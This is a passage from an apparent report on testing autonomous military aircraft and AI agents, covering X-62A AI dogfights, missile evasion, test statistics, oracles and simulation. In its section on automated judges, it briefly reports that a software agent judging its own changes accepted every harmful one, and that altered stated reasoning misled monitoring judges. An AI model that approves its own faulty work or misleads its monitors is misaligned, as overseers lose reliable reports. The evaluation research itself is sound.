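Testers could allow more leeway with the X-62A because a crew was aboard. Hobbs and colleagues write that the aircraft limits experiments to part of what an F-16 can do, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. It also has safety trips, automatic cut-offs that disconnect the experimental software and restore normal F-16 handling.

In December 2022, four organisations flew AI agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the team varied the starting conditions and used simulated adversaries. In 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against real F-16s with human pilots, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such tests in the air.

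Human pilots fly practice dogfights under training rules meant to prevent deaths, and the team held the agents to the same rules. The commandant of the Test Pilot School, quoted by The Debrief, said that these rules "codify the airmen's safety and ethical norms" and that the agents never violated them. In simulation, the agents had consistently beaten human pilots, but they had not been penalised for overloading the airframe. The team therefore also added structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

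The team increased the danger gradually. The agents first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally met their opponents nose to nose, passing as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. If that was their closing speed, the two aircraft would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. No safety pilot could notice and correct a mistake in that time, so the rules and the automatic protection had to take effect much earlier.

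In less than a year, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. (Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, so the total may have been higher.) Engineers loaded new agents from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. This pace was acceptable only because the safety pilots could disconnect any agent, so safety didn't depend on it. Because the software changed so much between early and late flights, an analyst can't simply combine their results.

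The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the automatic safety trips ended a run. The results of the fights are classified, and the programme's manager told Breaking Defense (2024) that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the system flew safely under supervision, but provides little basis for judging how well it fought.

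### Missile evasion and live intercepts

The X-62A's more recent flights have narrower tasks and clearer stopping rules. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (February 2026) reported that in late 2025 an agent in the Have Remy project dodged a simulated surface-to-air missile without any action by the pilot.

Aerospace America reports that, over about six flights in autumn 2025, the crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then chose how to fly until it dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded the safety limits. The crew then took over and either set up the next run or landed. This is a good example of a test that fixes the events but leaves the response to the system. The flights were also efficient, covering more than 100 test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*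 (2026). Engineers could reproduce a problem in simulation, fix it and send the aircraft an update within hours.

The leeway produced behaviour that no script would have contained. In one run, an agent banked right and pushed to go left, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. This left the crew floating out of their seats. Whether the manoeuvre was a clever escape or a fault, the team could observe it only because the plan allowed any manoeuvre inside the safety limits.

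Defense One reported a successful escape, but that doesn't establish a success rate. In some scenarios, no aircraft could have escaped. Participants told Aerospace America that they mainly wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real jet, and they agreed that it did.

In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). A parallel project used another supplier's agent to test updated safety constraints, which are meant to keep an agent within limits set by the operator. So the Air Force is still developing the safety constraints as well as the agents.

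### What an intervention does to the data

The wrong turn by the YFQ-42A, a collaborative combat aircraft, shows that a tester who steps in loses the chance to see whether the system would have recovered by itself. In autumn 2025, Search's job was to fly the jet if its agent needed overriding, with an expert on call. Search commanded a pre-planned heading, which was a recovery action in the sense above, except that a person did the monitoring. Stepping in was clearly right because there was a risk of collision, but nobody will ever know whether the software would have corrected itself ten seconds later. In February 2026 the jet completed what its manufacturer, GA-ASI (2026), calls its first semi-autonomous mission, but that success doesn't show what the software would have done without the override.

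One lost run hardly matters, but a series of them can change the result. Suppose the patrol aircraft starts 20 missions. It completes 16, of which 14 pass and two fail, and the monitor or the safety pilot cuts short the other four. The team can report three different pass rates:

| Treatment of the four interrupted runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 14 of 16, or 88% |
| Count them as failures | 14 of 20, or 70% |
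| Count them as passes, on the view that the monitor was too cautious | 18 of 20, or 90% |

Discarding interrupted runs usually makes the system look better than it is. Interruptions happen where the flying is difficult, such as near the closed square, so the remaining runs are easier than the mission. Counting every interruption as a failure makes the system look worse than it is. It also makes the score depend on the monitor's settings, so a team could improve the score by letting the aircraft get closer to danger.

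It is better to sort interruptions by cause, under rules written before the first flight. If a stranger's aircraft entered the range, the software didn't cause the interruption, and the team can fly the mission again. If the recording shows that the aircraft being tested could no longer have avoided the square, the run is a failure. The team should report the remaining cases as undecided. If one of the four interruptions was caused by a stranger's aircraft, one was a clear failure and two are undecided, the pass rate is between 14 and 16 out of 19, or 74% to 84%.

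An interrupted run still contains useful data. If the monitor ends a patrol after 90 minutes, the team can use the distances at which the radar detected boats. But it can't compare three smugglers caught in 90 minutes with five caught in three hours, because the other crews may have been waiting until later to move. If the monitor hands back control and the patrol continues, the aircraft resumes from a place that its software didn't choose, so a good result after that is partly due to the monitor.

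How much that matters depends on whether the monitor will be part of the finished aircraft. If it will, the air force is buying the software and the monitor together, so a patrol that succeeds after two interventions is a success for the pair, though the team should also report the number of interventions. If the monitor exists only for the test, the software won't have that protection in service. A test monitor can also make the software look worse than it is. The X-62A stays well inside an F-16's full capabilities, so an agent in Have Remy could lose a run for a manoeuvre that an ordinary F-16 could have flown safely.

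Sometimes the team can let the monitor run without acting. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 project called Have Raider, in which an aircraft's automatic collision avoidance only recorded when it would have stepped in, while a human safety pilot protected the aircraft. The patrol team could do the same at the closed square, because the closure is only simulated, but not at the real edge of the range, where an airliner might be on the other side. Suppose the monitor logs 12 alarms at the square and the aircraft turns away by itself after nine of them. With those settings, an active monitor would have interrupted nine sound decisions to prevent three violations, so the team would have a reason to let it act a little later.

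## Telling a good unexpected decision from a fault

Suppose the patrol aircraft leaves its lap and flies diagonally across the middle of the area. Nobody on the test team expected this, but it violates no limit. The aircraft may have found a better way to search, or its software may have gone wrong. In the gust test, the team could compare the flight with an expected response, but it has no expected response for this case.

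An oracle is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an observed behaviour was acceptable. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one when nobody can write down the right answer. *MetaSpace* (2026), which tests the spatial reasoning of AI agents that move through an environment, explains that the problem is acute for these agents because they plan routes while conditions change, so even experts struggle to label the correct answer. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls the oracle problem a major bottleneck in validating self-driving cars.

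It helps to divide the judgement into four questions:

- Did the mission succeed?
- Did the aircraft stay within its limits?
- Was the decision sound, given what the aircraft could know at the time?
- Did the aircraft reach it for a reason that will hold elsewhere?

The evaluation sheet for the patrol covers mission success and limits, but it can't answer the other two questions. Two aircraft might both cut the corner on a day when their radar reaches 20 miles, one because it has calculated that it will still see the whole open area, and the other because short laps scored well in training. They fly the same route and catch the same boats. When rough seas reduce the radar's reach to five miles, the aircraft that calculates coverage switches to parallel lanes, while the other keeps cutting the corner and leaves the middle unwatched.

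### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

Suppose the aircraft's radar picks up a faint echo that has a 30% chance of being a smuggler's boat and a 70% chance of being a wave. By going to look, the aircraft will catch the boat if there is one, but the lost time will let an average of 0.1 boats escape elsewhere. The expected gain is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 boats, so the aircraft should go, even though seven times in ten it will find only a wave and the detour will look like a mistake.

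In the notation used earlier for bounded decisions, an action a is sound if its expected score

E[U(a, s) | I]

is close to the best that any permitted action offers. I is the information available to the aircraft, and the average runs over all the situations s that fit this information. An outcome score uses only the one situation that actually occurred. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, makes the same distinction. It accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

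The patrol aircraft can therefore end up in any of four positions:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | With a radar reach of 20 miles, it cuts the corner early and reports all six boats | It does the same, but a squall that nobody forecast hides two boats from the radar |
| **Unsound decision** | It circles over the harbour for an hour, and all six boats happen to pass nearby | It does the same, and three boats cross unseen in the east |

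A mission score can often reward an aircraft that circles and gets lucky, or penalise one that takes a good shortcut and gets unlucky. Suppose an aircraft has a 90% chance of catching each boat on a good route and a 75% chance on a poor one, and each catch is independent of the others. If it must catch at least five of six boats to pass, it will pass 53% of missions on the poor route and fail 11% on the good one.

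### Rules that must always hold

The simplest oracle is a rule that must hold on every run, whatever the aircraft decides. The team writes these rules before the flight, and software checks the recording against them. For instance, the aircraft must never enter closed airspace or choose a route that would leave it with less than 30 minutes of fuel.

Phillips, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Envelopes for Defining Performance Metrics in Complex Scenarios*, point out that such a set of rules is useful even when incomplete. Engineers can therefore start with the most critical behaviour and add rules later.

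Rules can also cover the order of events, which matters for software agents in headquarters. An agent may produce an acceptable plan but do something unacceptable along the way, such as sending an order before anyone has approved it. Richard and colleagues describe trace assertions, which check the recorded sequence of actions and state changes instead of the agent's wording. One assertion might require an approval before every order. The same assertion works even if the agent words its plan differently each time, but someone first has to define which events count as an approval and an order.

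A rule can be wrong in a context its author didn't foresee, as the Navy's 80-metre rule was for a drone boat under tow. Rules also give only a yes-or-no answer, so they can't show that one permitted route is much better than another.

### Comparing related situations

Testers can sometimes check whether two outputs are consistent without knowing the correct value of either. *MetaSpace* gives the example of a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of x can run the program on x and on π − x. The two results should be equal, so a difference reveals a fault. This method is called metamorphic testing, and the rule that links the two runs is called a metamorphic relation.

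For the patrol aircraft, the team could run a mission in simulation, change one thing and run it again:

- Mirror the map, the wind and the starting position. The mirrored mission should go about as well as the original.
- Add a fishing boat far outside the patrol area. The route should stay the same.
- Reduce the radar's reach from 20 miles to five. The aircraft should switch from laps to lanes.

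The change in radar reach shows whether the aircraft chose its route by calculating coverage or just by picking short laps. The team should usually compare scores instead of exact tracks, since a tiny change can switch the aircraft between two equally good routes.

Researchers have used the method on drones and self-driving cars. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes an earlier tool called Decictor, which makes small changes to a driving scene that leave the best path unaffected. If the car then departs from that path, the tool has found a poor decision, even if the car didn't crash.

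Richard and colleagues describe a similar method for software agents called paired trajectory auditing. Testers run an agent with and without a new skill, find where the two sequences of actions diverge, and look for signs of harm at those points. This gives evidence of the skill's effect but doesn't show that either sequence was right.

A system can behave consistently and still be wrong. A program that returns zero for every number passes the sine test, and an aircraft that always flies home passes the mirror test. Finding valid relations is also hard, and often takes expertise and manual effort. A carelessly chosen relation produces false alarms, for example if the team mirrors the map but forgets the wind. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024) tests how well a drone follows commanded altitudes. One test exposed a failure that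 was of no interest because it involved flying upside down, which the drone wasn't designed to do.

### Ranges of acceptable behaviour

A behaviour envelope defines a range of acceptable behaviour and a way to score how well a system stays within it. Phillips and colleagues give it three parts: the context in which it applies, the expectations for that context, and a scoring function that allows partial credit.

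An envelope for the patrol might apply whenever a corner closes and the radar reaches at least 20 miles. The expectation is that no open part of the area goes unseen for long. If g is the longest gap in minutes, the score could be 1 for gaps up to 45 minutes, 0 for gaps of 75 minutes or more, and

(75 − g) / 30

in between. The lap that follows the edge, with a gap of 50 minutes, scores 0.83, and the early shortcut, with 46 minutes, scores 0.97. A route that nobody imagined gets a score in the same way. Limits such as closed airspace remain separate conditions for passing.

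The abstract of the paper by Phillips and colleagues describes an analysis of many simulated defensive counter-air missions, in which fighters protect an area from enemy aircraft. The paper instead works through a hypothetical strike mission, and it gives neither the number of simulated runs nor their results.

In that mission, three friendly aircraft each attack a missile site, and a fourth is to bomb a ground target. Just after the first three have used their weapons and left, three enemy aircraft that weren't in the briefing arrive. The fourth pilot now has no escort. Retreating abandons the target but saves the aircraft, so it gets a positive score. Fighting and being shot down gets a small negative one. The other pilots get credit for destroying their sites but lose some for leaving the fourth unprotected. No single decision explains the failure, so Phillips and colleagues add an envelope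 for the whole group, which measures how far its attack timing was from the best possible.

This helps explain why the mission failed, but it's a poor test of whether the pilots decided well, because the best timing depends on enemy aircraft that nobody had told them about. To judge their decisions, an analyst would have to work out the best timing from the briefing alone, with some allowance for unknown threats.

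The scores come largely from experts. Phillips and colleagues suggest refining them by running many random variations of a scenario in a Navy simulation, which would show the experts how missions tend to unfold. An envelope makes scoring consistent, since the same recording always gets the same score, but it can't correct a bad judgement about what deserves credit.

### Expert panels and automated judges

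When no formula covers a decision, the team can ask people who do the job. It might give five experienced patrol pilots the orders, the map and everything the aircraft had sensed before it left its lap. Before discussing the case with one another, each pilot lists the options they would accept and rates the aircraft's choice. If they disagree widely, the team learns that the case has no agreed answer.

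The panel must not know how the mission ended, because knowing the outcome can change how people judge a decision. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey in which participants rated a physician's decision to perform a risky heart operation on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.66 when they read that the operation had succeeded and 0.88 when they read that the patient had died. In a later round the gap was smaller, with averages of 1.64 and 1.04. The participants weren't pilots judging tactics, but a test team has little reason to assume that knowing the outcome wouldn't affect pilots too.

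Expert panels still have limits when the outcome is hidden. Phillips and colleagues note that experts rate simple scenarios consistently but become less consistent as the number of aircraft grows and there is no longer a single best option. Panels also take time. A four-hour patrol contains hundreds of small choices, so the team can send the panel only the most puzzling ones.

Software agents produce even more to review. For each step in a long sequence, a reviewer may have to check whether the agent chose the right tool, gave it the right inputs and used it at the right time. Richard and colleagues list cost as the main limitation of this labelling. One alternative is to have a language model read the recorded steps and grade them against written criteria.

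These automated judges are still unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no judge did well on every type of task, and other work in which judges gave different verdicts when the criteria were reworded but kept the same meaning. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening could change a judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections, so telling a judge to ignore all prior information isn't a complete solution.

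*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) measured both kinds of error in a small experiment with a software agent that repeatedly changed its own work. When the agent judged its own changes, it accepted every harmful one. A stronger model that had full access to the files and was told to reject by default still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Richard and colleagues recommend automated judges for exploration and for sorting cases, but not for certification, which seems right on this evidence.

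### Comparison with human crews

The team could also have ten human crews fly the same patrol in a simulator, with the same orders, radar and closure at 11:00, and compare their results with the aircraft's. If the crews leave no part of the area unseen for more than 55 minutes and the aircraft leaves none unseen for more than 46, its strange diagonal is at least no worse than ordinary practice.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends such baselines but warns that a relevant standard may not exist, that some need an expert to interpret them, and that human measures may not suit a machine's new abilities.

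Comparing an agent's results with a human's is generally safer than comparing their methods. *Behavior Bounding* describes an automated way to represent human and agent behaviour compactly and find differences between them. That can direct a tester to the right part of a recording, but a difference isn't necessarily a fault. A human pilot has good reason to avoid the push that lifted the X-62A's crew out of their seats, but the discomfort wouldn't matter in a jet with nobody aboard.

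The aircraft can also match the crews' decision for the wrong reason. It may choose the usual route because it has confused the closed square with bad weather, and the comparison will not show the error.

### Recording the system's internal state

To find out why an aircraft acted as it did, the team can record what happens inside its software. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this cognitive instrumentation. On the patrol, the recorder would store the aircraft's estimate of its own position, the software's map of the closed area, the radar range it assumed, the routes it considered and the score it gave each.

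Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers can't establish the dependability of complex decisions from mission results and outside observation alone. They divide the software's work into perception, reasoning and selection, since a failure in each needs a different repair. If the aircraft flies into the closed square, the recording might show any of these:

- **Flawed perception:** the software placed the aircraft two miles further south than it really was.
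- **Poor reasoning:** it knew its position and the closure, but predicted that the diagonal would miss the square.
- **A bad choice:** it predicted the crossing correctly and chose the route anyway.

Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish an incorrect picture of the world from an incomplete one. Their example is a car that senses the grip of its wheels but not the temperature. All its information may be correct, yet it could still brake badly on ice. Better reasoning would not supply the missing temperature, so the designers might have to add a sensor.

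They apply this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian at night in 2018. Writing before the official investigation had finished, they listed several possible explanations that an outside observer could not tell apart. The software might have mistaken the pedestrian for a harmless object, misjudged where the pedestrian was, or predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. It might also have recognised the danger correctly but left the braking to the safety driver, because its designers wanted to avoid too many false alarms.

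The last explanation describes a design decision that worked as intended. Sparrow and colleagues therefore ask whether a shortcoming is fixable, a trade-off or a limitation that users have to accept. A Doppler radar, which detects movement, should easily find fast vehicles, so if it misses them, something is broken. A more sensitive setting finds more slow vehicles but also raises more false alarms, so commanders have to choose the balance. A stationary vehicle may be impossible to distinguish from its background. For many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which problems are easy and which are hard.

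According to the guidebook, recording can be expensive, produce large volumes of data, and still fail to explain a learned component. Some software has no list of candidate routes to record, because a single network turns sensor readings directly into control movements. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that the division into perception, reasoning and selection isn't always clear, and that a system's internal picture may look nothing like a human's. Their paper dates from 2018, but in 2025 the guidebook still described the method as "emerging" and lacking resources.

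A software agent's written explanation is even less reliable as a record. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised automated judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. It's better to test a stated reason than to believe it. If the patrol aircraft logged good radar coverage as the reason for its diagonal route, the team can reduce the radar's range and see whether the route changes.

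None of these oracles gives a general way to measure how good a decision is. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that researchers could assess decisions in a specific scenario but had no theory for assessing them in general.

### Search's case for expecting surprises

An operator in combat may have only seconds to judge a manoeuvre that testers could investigate for days. Search argues that crews should expect surprises from autonomous aircraft and judge each one on its merits. Existing procedures treat behaviour that nobody programmed as a malfunction. This makes sense for software that follows fixed rules, but air forces buy agents partly because they can find solutions their operators didn't think of. Air forces lose that benefit if operators override everything they don't recognise. Search writes that an Air Force unwilling to give agents this freedom should buy remotely controlled drones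 or missiles instead.

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for collaborative combat aircraft. Search has reviewed them and says operators still have no guidance on judging whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken". Telling operators to expect the unexpected would be too vague. Search proposes a common manual for supervising agents on any aircraft, with risk ratings based on how hard each task is for the agent.

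How hard a task is for an agent can differ greatly from how hard it is for a person. A pilot with 20 years of close air support in an F-16 might struggle to switch to the B-2's strike mission. An agent has no concept of either mission, only inputs and outputs, so the manual would rate tasks such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release. Simulators would provide a "heatmap" of the agent's reliability at each task in different conditions. The rating would also depend on how much attention the operator can spare.

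Search gives no formula, but probability theory shows how an operator could use such a map. Let f be the share of runs in which the agent gets a task wrong, d the share of those faulty runs that surprise the operator, and n the share of sound runs that surprise the operator. Then

P(fault | surprise) = fd / (fd + (1 − f)n).

Suppose d is 0.8 and n is 0.1. In a rectangular patrol area, where the agent fails in 2% of runs, a surprising turn has a 14% chance of being a fault. In an L-shaped area, where it fails in 20% of runs, the same turn has a 67% chance.

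The right response also depends on the stakes. If letting a fault continue does C times as much harm as overriding a sound decision, the operator should override when the probability of a fault exceeds 1/(1 + C). If C is 3, the threshold is 25%, so the operator should leave the aircraft alone when the area is rectangular and step in when it is L-shaped. If the turn could cause a collision and C is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1% and the operator should step in in both cases. Search's override of the wrong turn fits this reasoning.

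### The case for treating every surprise as a fault

The calculation depends on numbers that may not exist. The U.S. Air Force's test safety policy of November 2022 allows numerical probabilities for operations with a well-developed database or sophisticated simulation. It warns that they are difficult to calculate with confidence in developmental testing, because the systems are new, complex and often unproven. Safety reviewers mostly rely on five levels of likelihood, described in words, combined with four levels of severity. If the simulator puts the agent's failure rate at 2% and the true rate in live flight is 20%, the operator will leave surprises alone even though two-thirds of them are faults. Search recognises part of this problem and recommends that operators consider whether live sensor data are as good as the training data.

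Porter and colleagues argued that even a good unexpected decision exposes a gap in the testers' model. A flaw in shared software also affects the whole fleet. Both are good reasons to treat each unexpected decision as a fault until someone has explained it.

Test programmes already do something similar after accidents. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, the type of aircraft that Search flew, had a mishap shortly after take-off in California. According to Aerospace Testing International, the manufacturer paused flight testing while it looked for the root cause, and gave no date for resuming. Few people would object to a pause after a mishap, but pausing for every odd turn would be far more expensive.

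Suppose a test programme produces 100 surprises, of which 20 are faults and 80 are sound decisions. If operators override all of them, they stop all 20 faults but also interrupt 80 sound decisions. If they instead judge each surprise with the same error rates as the stronger automated judge above, they miss eight faults and interrupt 30 sound decisions. Trained pilots may do better or worse than that judge. Under either policy, operators also miss faults that look normal.

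A less visible drawback of the strict policy is that it encourages engineers to make the software behave conventionally, since that is the easiest way to stay on schedule when they have to explain every surprise before the next flight. The aircraft will then cause fewer delays, but it may also lose the ability to find routes that people miss. If surprises are judged on their merits instead, an operator who has seen ten strange turns end well may stop looking closely at the eleventh, even though some of the ten may have ended well by luck.

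The two policies conflict less if the team decides separately what to do during a flight and what to record afterwards. When a monitor protects the aircraft and the unexpected behavior threatens nobody, the team can let it continue to see where it leads. Afterwards, they should still list it as a possible fault until they have found its cause and tested that explanation in related situations. This work also produces the measured failure rates that Search recommends giving operators, who will have no time to investigate. In the patrol test, the diagonal flight across the middle would stay on the list of unexplained events even if the aircraft had caught all six boats.

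## How many missions to run, and what simulation can add

The patrol aircraft's failure rates on individual tasks help an operator respond sensibly when it does something strange, and its failure rate on whole missions helps a commander decide whether to send it. A test team can only estimate these rates, and the estimates depend on how many missions the team runs and how it chooses them.

The simplest calculation allows no failures. If an aircraft succeeds in a share R of missions, and one mission doesn't affect the next, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is Rⁿ. The team picks an n large enough that an aircraft with a success rate of only R would probably fail at least once. If C is the confidence the team wants, this means Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives

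n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

| Success rate to show | Confidence | Missions, all successful | Time at one patrol a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | About three weeks |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | About ten months |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | More than eight years |

A confidence of 90% means that an aircraft with a success rate of 90% or lower would pass the test at most one time in ten. It doesn't mean that the aircraft has a 90% chance of being good enough.

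The team would also usually reject a good aircraft. One with a true success rate of 95% would complete 22 missions in a row only 32% of the time. If the team allows one failure, it needs 38 missions, and the same aircraft passes 43% of the time. Allowing two failures takes 52 missions.

The team has to choose its plan before the first flight. If it restarts the count after every failure without fixing anything, even an aircraft with a 90% success rate will reach 22 successes in a row after about 92 flights on average.

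### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the team samples test missions from the conditions the aircraft will meet in service, in the same proportions. Suppose the aircraft succeeds on 98% of patrols in calm seas and 60% in rough seas, and seas are rough on 30% of days. Its success rate in service will be about 87%. If the team tests only in calm seas, the aircraft has a 64% chance of completing 22 missions in a row, and the team would then wrongly conclude that it meets the 90% standard.

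Real differences between conditions can be larger than that. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a review of drones that follow instructions in ordinary language, describes agents that succeeded in 33.2% of runs in simulated environments they had seen before and 10.7% in new ones. Each figure applies only to the places where the researchers tested the agents.

Missions also have to be independent. Suppose the team flies four aircraft on each of six days, and all 24 patrols succeed. Patrols on the same day share the weather and the boat crews, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is ρ, then m patrols on one day are worth roughly

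m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 24 patrols are worth about ten, and they support a success rate of about 79% at 90% confidence instead of 91%. *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) has a similar limit. The researchers evaluated their search software 28 times on real aerial images of farmland, but they got the 28 runs by using seven image maps at four rotations each.

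Finally, the system must not change during the test. A software update changes it, but so can memory. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that retains information isn't the same test article from one week to the next. A team could erase the memory before every run, but the results would then apply only to an agent that has just started work. If a headquarters plans to leave an agent running for a month, each test run should arguably last a month.

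For such agents, the team also has to count missions, not steps. If an agent gets 299 separate steps right, the formula supports a success rate of 99% per step. At that rate, a plan with 20 steps that must all be right would succeed only about 82% of the time, even if the errors were independent. They may not be, because each step's output becomes the next step's input, so one early mistake can spoil several later steps.

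### Choosing conditions

Nobody can run all 30.5 billion combinations of the patrol's 15 factors, so the team has to choose which ones to test. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, the department's regulations require statistical methods to make that choice.

In a designed experiment, the team varies many factors at once according to a plan. If it reduces each factor to two levels, such as calm and rough seas, there are still 32,768 combinations, but it can estimate the average effect of every factor from 16 well-chosen runs. The sea is calm in eight of the runs and rough in the other eight, and the plan balances each of the other factors between the two groups. The difference between the groups' average scores is an estimate of the sea's effect.

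So few runs are enough only if the factors act separately. In the J-turn experiment, straightening out later helped the car at one speed and ruined the manoeuvre at another. A 16-run plan could not distinguish a joint effect like that from the effect of some unrelated factor. A larger standard plan, with 256 runs, can separate the effects of all 105 pairs of factors, as long as combinations of three or more factors have little effect of their own.

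A covering array instead guarantees that every pair of factor levels occurs together in at least one run. With five levels per factor, the patrol has 2,625 such pairs, such as thick fog with a weak radio link. Each run contains 105 of them, and 50 runs are enough to include them all. A fault that needs only fog and a weak link will therefore have at least one chance to appear. A fault that also needs a late closure may have none, because 50 runs can contain at most 40% of the possible triples. Covering arrays are useful for finding faults, but a single run per pair gives almost no information about how often a fault occurs.

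In a sequential design, the team uses early results to choose later runs or to stop. For example, it can end the 38-mission test at the second failure. An aircraft that succeeds on only 70% of missions would reach that point after about seven flights on average, which saves about 31 flights.

### Searching for the boundary

The team can also use earlier results to focus on the conditions where behaviour changes. Suppose a simulated aircraft stays out of the closed square when it gets 20 minutes' warning but flies into it with no warning. The team tries ten minutes, then five or 15 depending on the result, and keeps halving the interval. After eight runs it knows to within five seconds how much warning the aircraft needs. Testing at five-second steps would have taken about 240 runs.

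Halving requires a single crossing point, which the driving models that Gao and colleagues tested often lacked because they passed from some starting positions and failed from others close by. With several factors varying, the boundary is also a surface instead of a point. Search tools therefore fit a statistical model to the results so far and place the next runs where the output changes fastest or the model is least certain. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such a method to choose ethical tests for autonomous systems. It produced up to twice as many of the most useful test cases as the methods it was compared with, and covered the range of conditions 1.25 times as well.

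A search can find faults that ordinary testing misses. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) applied fuzzing, which feeds software unusual inputs and timings, to search-and-rescue drones in simulation. The fuzzing found seven kinds of failure in how the drones switched between flight modes, such as ignoring an order to land. The drones' developers had found only one of the seven in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The study covered only one system, but the developers were already testing it thoroughly by normal standards.

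### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

A team that searches for failures will see a higher failure rate than the aircraft would have in service. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of searching for failures in driving software. In one scenario, with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, 20% of runs failed with one search method and 60% with another. Both methods tested the same driving software, so these percentages measure how well each method finds failures.

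If the team knows how common each condition is, it can sometimes correct for this. Suppose it runs 200 simulated patrols, of which 150 are in rough seas with a late closure, because trouble seems likely there:

| Conditions | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | Share of patrols in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough seas and a late closure | 150 | 45 | 30% | 4% |
| Everything else | 50 | 1 | 2% | 96% |

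The raw failure rate is 46 out of 200, or 23%. Weighted by how often the conditions occur, it is

0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 2% = 3.1%.

This correction needs a good estimate of the 4%, and the team must have picked its runs at random within each group. If a program picked the runs individually, the analyst must know the probability of each pick. Sorokin and colleagues used a search that generated new scenarios from the most dangerous earlier ones, which doesn't provide those probabilities. A team that uses this kind of search should treat its results as a list of faults and estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample.

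### Rough simulations and accurate tests

Simulation can provide missions by the thousand, but the fastest simulations leave out the most. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends a cycle:

1. Run a large batch of fast, rough simulations to find out where the software easily succeeds, where it is bound to fail, and where the result is in doubt.
2. Spend the slow, accurate tests on the doubtful conditions.
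3. If the results agree, add more components or harder missions and start again.
4. If they disagree, look for a flaw in the rough simulation, repair it and run the batch again.

The guidebook advises starting with a single part, such as the detection software and its camera, and working up to the whole vehicle and then to groups of vehicles.

For the patrol aircraft, the rough simulation might show boats as dots and the radar's range as a circle, and let the aircraft turn on the spot. In an invented example, the team simulates 100,000 patrols. The aircraft comfortably meets the standard in 85,000, narrowly meets or misses it in 6,000, and fails badly in 9,000, mostly because the radar's range is too short.

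The team then uses a detailed simulator that includes waves, wind and radio delays. It runs 40 of the doubtful patrols and 22 picked at random from the easy ones. If all 22 succeeded, the formula would give 90% confidence that at least 90% of the easy patrols really are successes. But two fail, both because a strong tailwind carries the aircraft into the closed square as it turns. The team adds a turning circle and wind to the rough simulation and reruns all 100,000 patrols, which moves several thousand from easy to doubtful. Once the two simulations agree, the team flies a handful of the doubtful patrols with the real aircraft and compares its track with the simulated one.

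The guidebook doesn't include the 22 random checks. It says that conditions in which the software will easily succeed provide little useful evidence, but the team's only reason for thinking those conditions are easy is the rough simulation. Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict when a rough simulator would agree with a detailed one, and used the rough one only when it predicted agreement. They found 2.1 times as many failures as with the detailed simulator alone, using 31% fewer detailed runs. Even so, when they rechecked samples of scenarios that had passed in the rough simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for one driving system and 16% for another. A few random checks are worth running because test flights can't correct the rough simulation's mistakes if nobody looks for them.

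A mismatch between simulated and live results can be due to chance. Even if the simulation correctly predicts a 90% success rate, the aircraft will fail at least one of two live flights 19% of the time. The guidebook recommends statistical tests that compare the spread of the results as well as their average.

Speed may also be a problem. According to the guidebook, fast simulation should be able to examine "trillions of scenarios". At a millisecond each, 10,000 computers could run a trillion in a little over a day. But the guidebook also says that some autonomy software runs only in real time. Simulating a four-hour patrol with that software would take four hours, so the same computers could run only 60,000 patrols a day.

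### How well simulation predicts live results

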